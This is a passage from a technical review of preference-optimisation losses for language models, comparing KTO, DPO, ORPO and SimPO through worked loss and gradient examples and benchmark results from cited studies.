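Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when feedback is naturally binary, especially if one label is much more common than the other. For paired data, they expect DPO to do better if the preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may underfit. They expect KTO to do better if the preferences are noisier or more contradictory, and they consider most public preference datasets noisy.

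We can check *KTO*'s argument about contradictions on the example pair. If 60% of raters prefer y_w, the best DPO policy at β = 0.1 has a gap of log(0.6/0.4)/0.1, about 4.1, between the log-ratios. But the reference model gives y_l a log-probability 5.5 higher than y_w, so the fully trained policy would still be about four times as likely to produce the answer that most raters rejected. With only two possible answers and equal λ, every KTO update instead shifts probability towards the majority's choice. The drawback is that, given enough training, even a 51% majority would drive the other answer's probability towards zero. *KTO* acknowledges that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

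Code is a good test of the advice about clean data, because running a program shows whether it works. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, trained three code models of 1.5 to 6.7 billion parameters with labels from test suites. Neither DPO nor KTO was consistently better across seven benchmarks, and the largest difference was 2.4 percentage points, in KTO's favour. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared the two methods on GSM8K, using Qwen 2.5 models trained on pairs built from the benchmark's training problems. Their scores were within about two points at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion DPO led by 83.9% to 80.2%. The result at 7 billion fits the advice, but Li used the same learning rate for every method, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a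 rate two to ten times higher than DPO's.

*SeaPO* (2025) varied the quality of the pairs. When both answers in a pair might be correct, DPO's results were inconsistent and KTO improved modestly. When the researchers made the pairs clearer by inserting deliberate errors into the rejected answers, DPO improved as predicted, gaining almost four points, but KTO still did better. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) confirms that DPO is fragile, since its performance fell quickly as the researchers reversed more of the labels.

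KTO's tolerance of noise also has limits. Nechnech and colleagues developed a version of KTO that labels each function in a program separately, then replaced the test results with labels from a language model, GPT-5.4 mini. These labels matched the tests on 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of working ones, and training on them made the model worse. KTO's fading gradient can filter out isolated outliers, but these errors were too common and too one-sided for that.

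General chat comparisons are also inconclusive. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports average scores across four models on the MT-Bench chat benchmark of 8.78 for KTO, 9.05 for DPO and 8.98 for SimPO, but one model, a Mistral, accounts for almost all of KTO's deficit. KTO failed more severely in *From Baselines to Preferences* (Arcan, 2026), which used the methods to sort clinical interviews into four mental-health classes. KTO's best macro-F1, an average of accuracy scores across the classes, was 0.120 in every setting, while DPO reached 0.349. KTO's average recall was exactly 0.25, which is what a model scores by giving every interview the same label. Rebalancing the classes changed nothing, so the training set-up may be as much the cause as the loss.

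## ORPO and the odds-ratio penalty

ORPO uses a single loss to combine preference training with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce good answers. Jiwoo Hong, Noah Lee and James Thorne of KAIST proposed it in *ORPO* after finding that supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers also makes rejected answers more likely.

### What supervised fine-tuning does to rejected answers

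Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M on only the preferred answers in the Anthropic-HH dataset. The log-probability of the rejected answers rose too, and sometimes ended up higher than that of the preferred ones.

The supervised loss has no term for the rejected answer, so nothing stops its probability from rising during training. Two answers to one prompt usually share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so a model that learns to write one gets better at writing the other. Some of this adaptation is useful, because it also teaches a model trained on web text to hold a conversation. Hong and colleagues wanted to keep it and add a mild penalty on the rejected answer. They drew on unlikelihood training, a 2019 method that can discourage repetition by penalising the probability of tokens the model has just used. That method needs a list of unwanted tokens, whereas ORPO uses the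 rejected answer.

### The loss

ORPO scores an answer by p, its geometric mean probability per token, and converts p into odds:

p(y|x) = exp(log π(y|x)/|y|), odds(y|x) = p(y|x)/(1 − p(y|x))

The loss for one pair is

L_ORPO = −log p(y_w|x) − λ log σ(log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x))

The first term is the supervised loss on the preferred answer, averaged over its tokens. The second is the odds-ratio penalty, and λ sets its weight. Both terms use p, so ORPO normalises for length. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) point out in *RainbowPO* that ORPO did this before SimPO, although length normalisation later became known as one of SimPO's main ideas.

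For the example pair from the first section, the values are:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average log-probability | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| p | 0.549 | 0.449 |
| Odds | 1.216 | 0.816 |
| Log-odds | 0.196 | −0.203 |

The log odds ratio is 0.399, about twice the log probability ratio of 0.2. The penalty is −log σ(0.399), about 0.513. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.6 + 0.051, or 0.651.

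Hong and colleagues explain odds of k as meaning that the model is k times more likely to produce the answer than not. That would be true if p were the probability of the whole answer, but p is a per-token average. Odds make a difference in ORPO only because of this length normalisation. The policy's chance of writing the preferred answer word for word is e⁻¹², about six in a million, and at such small values odds and probabilities are practically equal. Without the averaging, the log odds ratio for this pair would be −4.000, the same as the log probability ratio to three decimal places.

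### The gradient and its two factors

The derivative of −log σ(t) is −1/(1 + eᵗ), and here eᵗ is the odds ratio. The log-odds equal log p − log(1 − p), so a small rise in log p raises them by 1/(1 − p) times as much. Combining the two gives the gradient of the penalty:

∇L_OR = −δ · [∇log p(y_w|x)/(1 − p(y_w|x)) − ∇log p(y_l|x)/(1 − p(y_l|x))]

δ = 1/(1 + odds(y_w|x)/odds(y_l|x))

The factor δ plays the same role as the sigmoid factor in DPO's gradient, shrinking as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. For the example pair, δ is 0.401.

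For this pair, the bracket raises the preferred answer's probability with a weight of 2.22 and lowers the rejected answer's with a weight of 1.82. The likelier answer gets the larger weight, so training pushes harder to raise the preferred answer when the pair is ranked correctly and to lower the rejected one when it isn't.

The published derivation of the gradient omits the minus sign in front of δ. It also wrongly describes 1/(1 − p) as amplifying the gradient when p is low. The factor grows with p, from 1.01 at p = 0.01 to 100 at p = 0.99. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient with the correct sign.

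δ limits this amplification only for the preferred answer, where it shrinks as fast as 1/(1 − p) grows. If the preferred answer has p = 0.5 and the rejected one has p = 0.99, as it might if the model had memorised it, the combined weight on the rejected answer is 99.

The penalty is weak at ordinary probabilities. With λ = 0.1, the full loss raises the probability of the preferred answer in the example pair with a weight of 1.089 (1 from the supervised term and 0.089 from the penalty) and lowers that of the rejected answer with a weight of 0.073.

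### Why odds instead of probabilities

ORPO's penalty uses the log odds ratio instead of the log probability ratio, log p(y_w|x) − log p(y_l|x), which Hong and colleagues argue would be too harsh when preference training and supervised training happen together. They drew 50,000 pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1, treated them as probabilities, and found that the log odds ratios were more spread out than the log probability ratios. The log-sigmoid loss becomes small only when its input is large. If the input is a log probability ratio, the model has to separate the two answers further to reach the same loss, and it may do this by suppressing the rejected answer's tokens too strongly. Hong and colleagues consider this dangerous for a model that has not yet adapted to the kind of text it is learning to write.

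A training run on UltraFeedback supports them. The average log-probability of rejected answers soon fell below −4 (p below 0.02) with the probability ratio, but with the odds ratio it did so only after the model had begun to overfit.

The size of the difference depends on p. The next table shows how low the rejected answer's p must fall to reduce the penalty to 0.1 if the preferred answer's p stays fixed.

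| p of preferred answer | Rejected p needed, probability ratio | Rejected p needed, odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 0.549 | 0.058 | 0.113 |
| 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.486 |
| 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.912 |

When an answer's probability p is close to zero, 1 − p is close to one, so the odds nearly equal the probability, and the odds-ratio and probability-ratio penalties require nearly the same suppression. When p is close to one, the odds-ratio penalty requires far less. Its protection against excessive suppression is therefore weakest for answers to which the model still assigns a low probability, and grows as supervised training raises p. However, Hong and colleagues were mainly concerned with models new to the domain, for which these probabilities are still low.

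Part of the difference is also scale. Hong and colleagues plotted the log probability ratio multiplied by β = 0.2 and by β = 1. For uniform random numbers, multiplying it by about 1.8 would give it the same spread as the log odds ratio. For the example pair, a β of 2 gives 0.4, almost exactly the log odds ratio. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned a scaling constant for every method, they found no consistent difference between losses that use odds and losses that use DPO's log-ratios. However, they compared the losses after a separate supervised stage, so they did not test the merged setting that Hong and colleagues had in mind.

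### How close the penalty is to a length-normalised DPO loss

Zhao and colleagues make the relationship between the two ratios precise with an upper bound. Writing p_w and p_l for the two answers' values of p, they prove that

−log σ(log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x)) ≤ −log σ((log p_w − log p_l)/(1 − p_l))

The right-hand side is a DPO loss with length normalisation and no reference model, in which 1/(1 − p_l) replaces β. This factor varies by pair. It is about 1 when the rejected answer is very unlikely and 10 when p_l is 0.9, so the loss reacts most strongly to a given difference in average log-probability when the rejected answer is likely.

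For the example pair, β is 1.82 and the bound is 0.528, close to the actual penalty of 0.513. The bound loosens as the probabilities of the two answers move apart. With p_w = 0.9 and p_l = 0.1, the penalty is 0.012 and the bound is 0.083.

Zhao and colleagues assume in their proof that the preferred answer already has the higher p. The bound holds without this assumption because the log-odds are a convex function of log p. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, and the right-hand side comes from the tangent at the rejected answer. The bound therefore also covers wrongly ranked pairs, which preference training most needs to correct.

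### The original experiments

Hong and colleagues trained Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Mistral (7 billion) only on UltraFeedback, with λ set to 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. AlpacaEval 1 measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. AlpacaEval 2 compares the model's answers with GPT-4's instead, so its scores are much lower.

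| Model | AlpacaEval 1 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2, supervised fine-tuning | 48.4 | 0.1 |
| Phi-2, supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 50.6 | 0.8 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B | 71.3 | 5.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13B | 81.1 | 7.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, ORPO | 81.3 | 9.4 |
| Zephyr β (Mistral 7B, DPO) | 90.6 | 11.0 |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 87.9 | 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO on cleaned data | 91.4 | 12.2 |

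The two Mistral models were trained only on single-turn conversations. On MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations, they scored 7.23 and 7.32 out of 10, comparable to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat.

The scores for Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr come from public leaderboards, and their developers trained them on different data, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the loss. Phi-2 offers a controlled comparison, but its DPO baseline looks weak. The same DPO recipe produced a Llama 2 model whose output Hong and colleagues could not evaluate. They take this as a sign that ORPO learns quickly from limited data, but DPO's learning rate is at least as likely an explanation. They trained DPO at 5 × 10⁻⁶, while Gorbatovski and colleagues later got their best DPO results at 3 × 10⁻⁷ for Mistral 7B and 10⁻⁶, the highest rate they tried, for Llama 3.1 8B. Hong and colleagues also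 allowed ORPO up to ten passes through the data, compared with one for supervised fine-tuning and three for DPO.

Results were more mixed for smaller OPT models. On Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, a reward model scored ORPO's answers above those from supervised fine-tuning and PPO in at least 65% of cases at every size. Against DPO, ORPO's win rate on Anthropic-HH was 41.7% at 125 million parameters, 49.4% at 350 million and 70.9% at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback it rose only from 48.8% to 57.8%. Hong and colleagues interpret this as an advantage that grows with model size, but the evidence comes from only three small models.

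Phi-2 gave more similar answers to the same prompt when trained with ORPO than with DPO (an average cosine similarity of 0.89 against 0.80 across five answers), but less similar answers to different prompts (0.52 against 0.60).

### What a single stage saves

ORPO needs neither a separate supervised stage nor a reference model. Without the reference model, it makes two forward passes per pair instead of DPO's four. Both methods run backward passes only through the policy, and a backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so ORPO does about a quarter less work per pair than DPO. The saving is smaller if DPO's reference passes are run once and their results reused.

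### Choosing λ and the learning rate

Hong and colleagues varied λ on Mistral 7B with UltraFeedback. At λ = 0.1, the preferred answers became more likely, the rejected ones did not become less likely, and the two stayed close in likelihood. At 0.5, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely and the gap between them widened, although both terms of the loss push the preferred answer's likelihood up. Lowering the likelihood of the rejected answers evidently also lowered the likelihood of what they shared with the preferred ones. With the smaller OPT-350M at λ = 1.0, the rejected answers also became less likely, but the preferred answers became more likely, by about as much as under supervised fine-tuning alone.

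On MT-Bench, Mistral trained with λ = 1.0 did worse than with λ = 0.1 on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better on role-play and the humanities. Hong and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty fits the model too closely to the preferred answers in the training data, which helps with open-ended questions but not with questions that have one right answer.

Gorbatovski and colleagues made a different recommendation with Llama 3.1 8B. They tried λ from 0.1 to 1.0 and found 1.0 best, especially after two passes through the data. More importantly, they tested splitting ORPO into two stages. They first fine-tuned the model on UltraFeedback's preferred answers, then applied the odds-ratio penalty without the supervised term. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers, and from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts.

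| Starting model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Full ORPO loss | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Fine-tuned | Full ORPO loss | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuned | Odds-ratio penalty only | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| Fine-tuned | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

The full loss did no better from the fine-tuned model than from the base model, so the improvement came from removing the supervised term from preference training. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that this term was redundant because one can rewrite the penalty as

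−log p_w − log(1 − p_l) + log(p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w))

and the first part is the supervised loss. This overstates the overlap, since the last part also depends on p_w and cancels much of the first as the rejected answer becomes unlikely. For the example pair, the penalty pushes the preferred answer up with 89% of the supervised term's strength, but if the rejected answer's p fell to 0.01, this would drop to about 2%. *ASFT* (2024) introduced a method whose penalty keeps only the first two parts, on the grounds that Bradley-Terry losses lower rejected answers faster than they raise preferred ones. After a separate supervised stage it scored 16.4% on AlpacaEval 2, well below ORPO's penalty, so the last part seems to help.

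Zhao and colleagues also found that adding a supervised term to length-normalised DPO lowered the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 44.3% to 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but by only one point with Llama 3 70B as the judge. One pass of ORPO left Llama 3 8B Instruct's win rate unchanged at 22.9%.

The right learning rate depends on which version of ORPO one uses. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests, the best rate was 10⁻⁵ for the full loss on a base model and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the penalty alone on a fine-tuned model. They also multiplied the log odds ratio by a constant β, which the original loss fixes at 1. Tuning β added 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2. The best values of β were between 0.2 and 0.7 for chat and summaries, but between 0.001 and 0.005 for mathematics with Qwen 2.5 models.

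*PsyLite Technical Report* (2025) describes what can happen without such a search. While its psychological counselling model was training, the gap between preferred and rejected answers stayed near zero, and the model ranked pairs correctly only about half the time. The developers lacked the time and computing power to find better settings, so they kept the best checkpoint from a run at 5 × 10⁻⁶.

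Running ORPO's penalty after supervised fine-tuning makes training two stages instead of one, but still requires no reference model. The supervised stage can be short. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 10% of the UltraChat dataset, about 21,000 conversations, let every method they tested reach at least 95% of its full-data score. With only 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO did better than ORPO, so a reference model may be most useful when the supervised stage is very small.

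## SimPO, length normalisation and the target margin

SimPO replaces DPO's log-ratios with the policy's average log-probabilities per token and adds a target margin. Meng and colleagues designed it because DPO's loss on a pair of answers can fall while the policy still gives the worse answer a higher probability per token.

### When log-ratios and likelihoods disagree

DPO's implicit reward depends on the reference model, but the trained model generates text without it. A pair can therefore have the right order by log-ratio but the wrong one by likelihood. Both orders are right for the example pair from the first section. But suppose the preferred answer had a log-probability of −20 before training and −18 after it, and nothing else changed. The log-ratios would still be 2 and 0.5, and the DPO loss would still be 0.621. The preferred answer's average log-probability would be −0.9 per token,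 against −0.8 for the rejected answer, so the rejected answer would still be more likely per token.

Meng and colleagues found this mismatch in almost half of the pairs DPO had ranked correctly. They also cite work from the same period which found that existing DPO models' average log-probabilities ranked pairs no better than chance. SimPO removes the mismatch by using the average log-probability as the reward. On held-out pairs, SimPO's reward also matched the preference labels more often than DPO's did.

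How much the disagreement matters depends on how a model generates text. Meng and colleagues say that generation is approximately guided by average log-probability. This is true of beam search, which keeps several candidate answers and ranks them, and developers also use the average to score multiple-choice options. Chat models, however, usually sample one token at a time. Meng and colleagues' own tests used sampling on AlpacaEval 2 and the most likely token at each step on Arena-Hard. Neither method compares the averages of complete answers, so ranking answers better by average doesn't guarantee better output. The case for SimPO therefore depends more on its benchmark results than on this argument.

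### The loss and its gradient

The loss for one pair is

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

An answer's implicit reward is β times its average log-probability, and SimNPO uses the same reward for unlearning. With β = 2, the example pair has rewards of −1.2 and −1.6, a gap of 0.4. With γ = 0, the loss is −log σ(0.4), about 0.513. With γ = 0.5, the gap is 0.1 below the margin, so the loss is −log σ(−0.1), about 0.744.

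The gradient is

∇L_SimPO = −β · s · [∇log π(y_w|x)/|y_w| − ∇log π(y_l|x)/|y_l|]

s = σ( (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) + γ )

The factor s plays the same role as the sigmoid factor in DPO's gradient, but it depends only on the policy and the margin. DPO's factor starts at 0.5 for every pair, whereas s differs between pairs from the first step and is largest where the model already gives the rejected answer a higher average log-probability than the chosen one.

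SimPO also divides each answer's gradient by the answer's length. For the example pair with γ = 0.5, s is 0.525. The update raises the log-probability of every token in the 20-token preferred answer with a weight of 0.0525 and lowers that of every token in the 10-token rejected answer with a weight of 0.105, so the two answers have the same total weight. DPO with β = 0.1 gives every token in both answers a weight of 0.046, so the longer answer has twice the total weight of the shorter one. Meng and colleagues say this can let long answers dominate DPO training.

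Dividing by length also explains why SimPO's β looks large. Meng and colleagues used values of 2.0 and 2.5 in their main experiments, while their search for DPO's β covered 0.01 to 0.1. For a 200-token answer, a β of 2 divided by the length is 0.01, at the bottom of DPO's range.

### Why summed log-probabilities favour long answers

Without the reference model, a loss that still used summed log-probabilities would train on the difference between the two answers' totals. In the example pair, the preferred answer has 20 tokens and a total of −12, while the rejected answer has 10 tokens and a total of −8. If the rejected answer's total stays fixed, the preferred answer's total has to rise to −8 to tie. That is an average of −0.4 per token, compared with −0.8 for the rejected answer, so training has to make the model unusually confident about the tokens of long answers.

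If we swap the labels so that the 10-token answer is the better one, it already leads by 4 on the totals, although its average is lower. With β = 1 and no margin, the sigmoid factor is 0.018 for this pair, compared with 0.982 for the original one. Training therefore concentrates on pairs whose better answer is longer.

Meng and colleagues found both effects when they trained SimPO without length normalisation. When the preferred answer was shorter than the rejected one, it tended to end up with a lower average log-probability. With normalisation, the preferred answers had the higher average at every difference in length. On held-out text, the Spearman rank correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length was 0.82 without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. SimPO's value was similar to the one before preference training. DPO's value lies in between because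 its reference model cancels much of the effect of length.

The correlation describes which texts a model assigns high probability and is a poor guide to how long the model's answers are. SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were up to 26% longer than DPO's. Meng and colleagues reply that SimPO's length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. It was higher in three of their four main settings, but with Mistral-Instruct the raw rate was higher, at 34.8% against 32.1%.

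### Separating normalisation from the missing reference model

Meng and colleagues separated the effects of SimPO's changes to DPO by removing length normalisation and the margin from SimPO one at a time, and later adding each to DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Mistral-Base" is a 7-billion-parameter base model that they fine-tuned on public conversations before preference training on UltraFeedback. "Mistral-Instruct" is a released chat model that they trained on pairs of its own answers.

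| Loss | Mistral-Base (%) | Mistral-Instruct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |

Removing length normalisation lowered SimPO's scores the most, to well below DPO's. The Mistral-Base model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 became 26% longer and fell into repetitive patterns. The summed loss may cause the repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and adds length while barely lowering the total log-probability. Excess length cannot fully explain the lower scores, because the Mistral-Instruct model without normalisation wrote slightly shorter answers on the same benchmark and its win rate still fell by 13 points.

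On Mistral-Base, DPO with length normalisation came within half a point of SimPO, so most of SimPO's advantage over DPO there has little to do with dropping the reference model. On Mistral-Instruct, normalisation lowered DPO's win rate by five points. Meng and colleagues explain that the UltraFeedback pairs have a strong length bias, while the pairs sampled from Mistral-Instruct have similar lengths. This accounts for why normalisation did not help on Mistral-Instruct, but not for why it lowered the win rate.

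R-DPO, another method in the comparison, corrects DPO for length by adding a term proportional to the difference between the two answers' lengths. It beat DPO by 2.3 points with Mistral-Base and scored within one point of DPO in the other three settings.

Zhao and colleagues also added length normalisation to DPO, using Llama 3 8B Instruct. The length-controlled win rate rose from 41.9% to 44.3%, and the answers became about 10% shorter. They then combined the components that had helped into a single method, RainbowPO. Removing length normalisation from it lowered the score by six points, more than removing either of the other components they tested. Normalisation thus helped DPO in two of these three cases, whereas SimPO did much worse without it in both of its tests.

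### What the margin changes

The margin enters the gradient only through s. The table shows s for different gaps between the two rewards.

| Reward gap | s with γ = 0 | s with γ = 0.5 | s with γ = 1.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.032 |

The target margin γ has little effect on pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong, because their weight in the gradient is already close to its maximum. It matters mainly for pairs already in the right order, where a γ of 1.6 can make that weight nearly five times larger.

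A value of γ means little without the β that goes with it. The expression inside the sigmoid is β times the difference between the average log-probabilities, minus γ. It reaches zero when that difference equals γ/β, so this ratio is the margin measured per token. In the example pair, the difference is 0.2 and the ratio is 0.25, so the pair falls short by 0.05 per token. These are the values Meng and colleagues used:

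| Setting | β | γ | γ/β | Equivalent ratio of per-token probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better-ranked data | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

The largest γ in the table, 3, gives one of the smaller margins when divided by β. These ratios also help explain the ablation. Setting γ to zero lowered the score by 4.7 points on Mistral-Base, where the margin was largest, and by only 1.2 on Mistral-Instruct, where it was smallest. Meng and colleagues recommend a γ between 0.5 and 1.5 for all of their main settings, but their best values for both Mistral models lie outside that range.

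Raising γ made the policy rank more held-out pairs correctly, while its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 first rose and then fell. The two measures can diverge because ranking accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher average log-probability per token. A larger margin widens the gap between the averages, but training can do this by lowering both. Suppose the averages in the example pair fall from −0.6 and −0.8 to −1.6 and −2.8. With β = 2 and γ = 1.6, the loss improves from 1.46 to 0.37, although the preferred answer's geometric mean probability per token has dropped from 0.55 to 0.20. The lost probability has to go to other texts, for which there are no preference judgements.

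Meng and colleagues observed this kind of fall in the average log-probability of preferred answers when they raised γ. They report that a large enough margin can make the model degenerate. They suggest that there is a trade-off between fitting the preferences and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated, and leave that trade-off to future work.

*IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that SimPO's win rates were highly sensitive to γ when β was held at 2.5. It instead trains a separate classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones and uses the classifier's output to set a different margin for each pair. The length-normalised version beat SimPO's length-controlled win rate by 1.6 points in one of four settings and fell short by 2.2 to 4.8 points in the others. A well-chosen constant margin is therefore hard to beat, at least on these benchmarks.

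### The margin as a substitute for the reference model

Adding a margin did not improve DPO. In the ablation table, it made no difference on Mistral-Base and lowered the score by almost four points on Mistral-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO's results with Llama 3 steadily worsened as the margin grew.

Meng and colleagues explain this by rearranging DPO's loss. It is a loss on summed log-probabilities with a different margin for each pair, equal to

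β [log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

For the example pair with β = 0.1, this margin is −0.55. It is negative because the reference model gives the longer, preferred answer a lower total log-probability. DPO therefore already has a margin that varies from pair to pair, and adding a constant to it may not help.

Zhao and colleagues interpret SimPO's γ as an imaginary reference model that puts the preferred answer ahead in every training pair, always by the same ratio of per-token probabilities. Length-normalised DPO with this reference has exactly SimPO's loss if the ratio is exp(γ/β), not exp(γ) as they state. On this view, SimPO replaces a real reference model that makes mistakes with one that ranks every pair correctly but gives easy and hard pairs the same margin.

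Zhao and colleagues tested a mixture of SimPO and length-normalised DPO that takes part of its margin from the real reference model and the rest from γ. Its length-controlled win rate was 47.5%, compared with 44.3% for length-normalised DPO. They report that it also beat SimPO, but the best SimPO model in their final comparison scored 48.4%, so the gain over a fully tuned SimPO is uncertain. The gain over length-normalised DPO fell to half a point when the judge was Llama 3 70B instead of GPT-4 Turbo.

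### SimPO against the other objectives

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other methods in four settings. The two Llama 3 8B settings follow the same plan as the two Mistral ones. The table gives the length-controlled win rates of the five main objectives on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral-Base (%) | Mistral-Instruct (%) | Llama-3-Base (%) | Llama-3-Instruct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
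| Starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, and DPO beat IPO, KTO and ORPO in every setting. Raw win rates in these tests have a standard deviation of about 1 to 1.4 points, so SimPO's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led DPO by 4.7 to 7.5 points in three settings, but by only 1.2 with Llama-3-Instruct, which is within the margin of error. CPO, which uses summed log-probabilities, beat SimPO on Arena-Hard with Mistral-Instruct, and its answers were about 50% longer. The methods scored nearly the same on MT-Bench.

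The SimPO paper ran all of these methods and searched for the best settings of each, which is more care than many such comparisons take, but the search was uneven. Apart from the learning rate, it covered twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO and only three or four settings each for DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO, so SimPO had more chances to do well.

The highest learning rate in the search was 10⁻⁶ for every method. This limit may also have worsened the results of KTO and the full ORPO loss, which tend to need higher rates than DPO.

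Two other groups have since compared the same five methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Both used ArmoRM, a stronger ranking model, to choose pairs from five answers sampled from the model for each UltraFeedback prompt, as Meng and colleagues did in a later round of tests. The results are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Meng and colleagues (%) | Jang and colleagues (%) | Zhao and colleagues, one pass (%) |
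| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 26.0 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 48.2 | 46.6 | 38.0 |
| IPO | 46.8 | 48.0 | 34.8 |
| KTO | 34.1 | 32.0 | 35.6 |
| ORPO | 38.1 | 35.7 | 22.9 |
| SimPO | 53.7 | 50.7 | 48.0 |

SimPO comes first in every column, leading the runner-up by 2.7 to 10 points, but the order of the other methods changes. Jang and colleagues also repeated the two Mistral settings, and their results were within 1.5 points of the originals for all five methods. Because their experiments closely follow Meng and colleagues' set-up and use the same datasets, they are good evidence that the results are repeatable, but weaker evidence that SimPO would come first on other data.

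SimPO's lead over DPO depends on how long the models are trained. Zhao and colleagues found that two more passes through the data raised DPO's win rate to 43.7%, while SimPO's barely changed, at 48.4%, so the gap fell from ten points to under five. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the gap was less than one point, and DPO had the higher raw win rate. Meng and colleagues had chosen a single pass for every method after preliminary tests.

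Better-ranked data also narrowed some differences. When Meng and colleagues ranked the data with ArmoRM, DPO and SimPO both had a raw win rate of 47.5%. SimPO still led on length-controlled win rate because its answers were 11% shorter.

Jang and colleagues' Arena-Hard results suggest that some of the remaining difference comes from presentation. They report a style-controlled win rate, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. On this measure, SimPO led DPO by 7.4 points with Mistral-Base but by only 0.3 to 1.7 points in the other three settings, and it was slightly behind ORPO with Mistral-Instruct.

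Meng and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 9B, where SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 72.4% and DPO's was 67.8%. Language models judged this comparison and the earlier ones. To get human judgements, they submitted the SimPO model to Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models. It placed 25th in September 2024, while the original Gemma model had placed 36th, which shows that users also preferred the trained model. The DPO model was not entered, so the votes do not compare SimPO with DPO.

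### Run time and tuning

Jang and colleagues measured 1.5 hours for a SimPO run and 2 hours for a DPO run on sixteen A100 processors, a saving similar to the 20% that Meng and colleagues had found. But Jang and colleagues counted 18 combinations of β and γ to try for SimPO and three values of β for DPO, so a full search would take 27 hours for SimPO and 6 for DPO. SimPO saves time only for someone who already has good values for both constants, and the values in Meng and colleagues' experiments varied a good deal between models.

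### Staying close to the starting model

SimPO's loss has no reference model, but Meng and colleagues still measured a fairly small KL divergence between the trained policy and the model it started from. They credit a low learning rate, preference data that cover many kinds of task, and language models' general ability to learn from new data without forgetting what they knew. They measured the divergence on the preferred answers of held-out pairs, so it shows how far the policy has moved on text like the training data and could miss a change in the text the policy generates itself.

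A larger β reduced the divergence, even though SimPO's β, unlike DPO's, does not set the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Instead, a larger β makes the training signal from a pair fade sooner as the preferred answer's lead grows. For example, with a margin of 0.3 per token and a preferred answer that leads by 0.6, s is still 0.35 at β = 2 but only 0.05 at β = 10. At the larger β, that pair does little to move the policy further.

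On Mistral-Base, a smaller β gave a higher win rate even though the model diverged further from its starting point. Meng and colleagues suspect that staying close to a weak starting model has little value. With Llama-3-Instruct, a β of 10 worked better in some tests.

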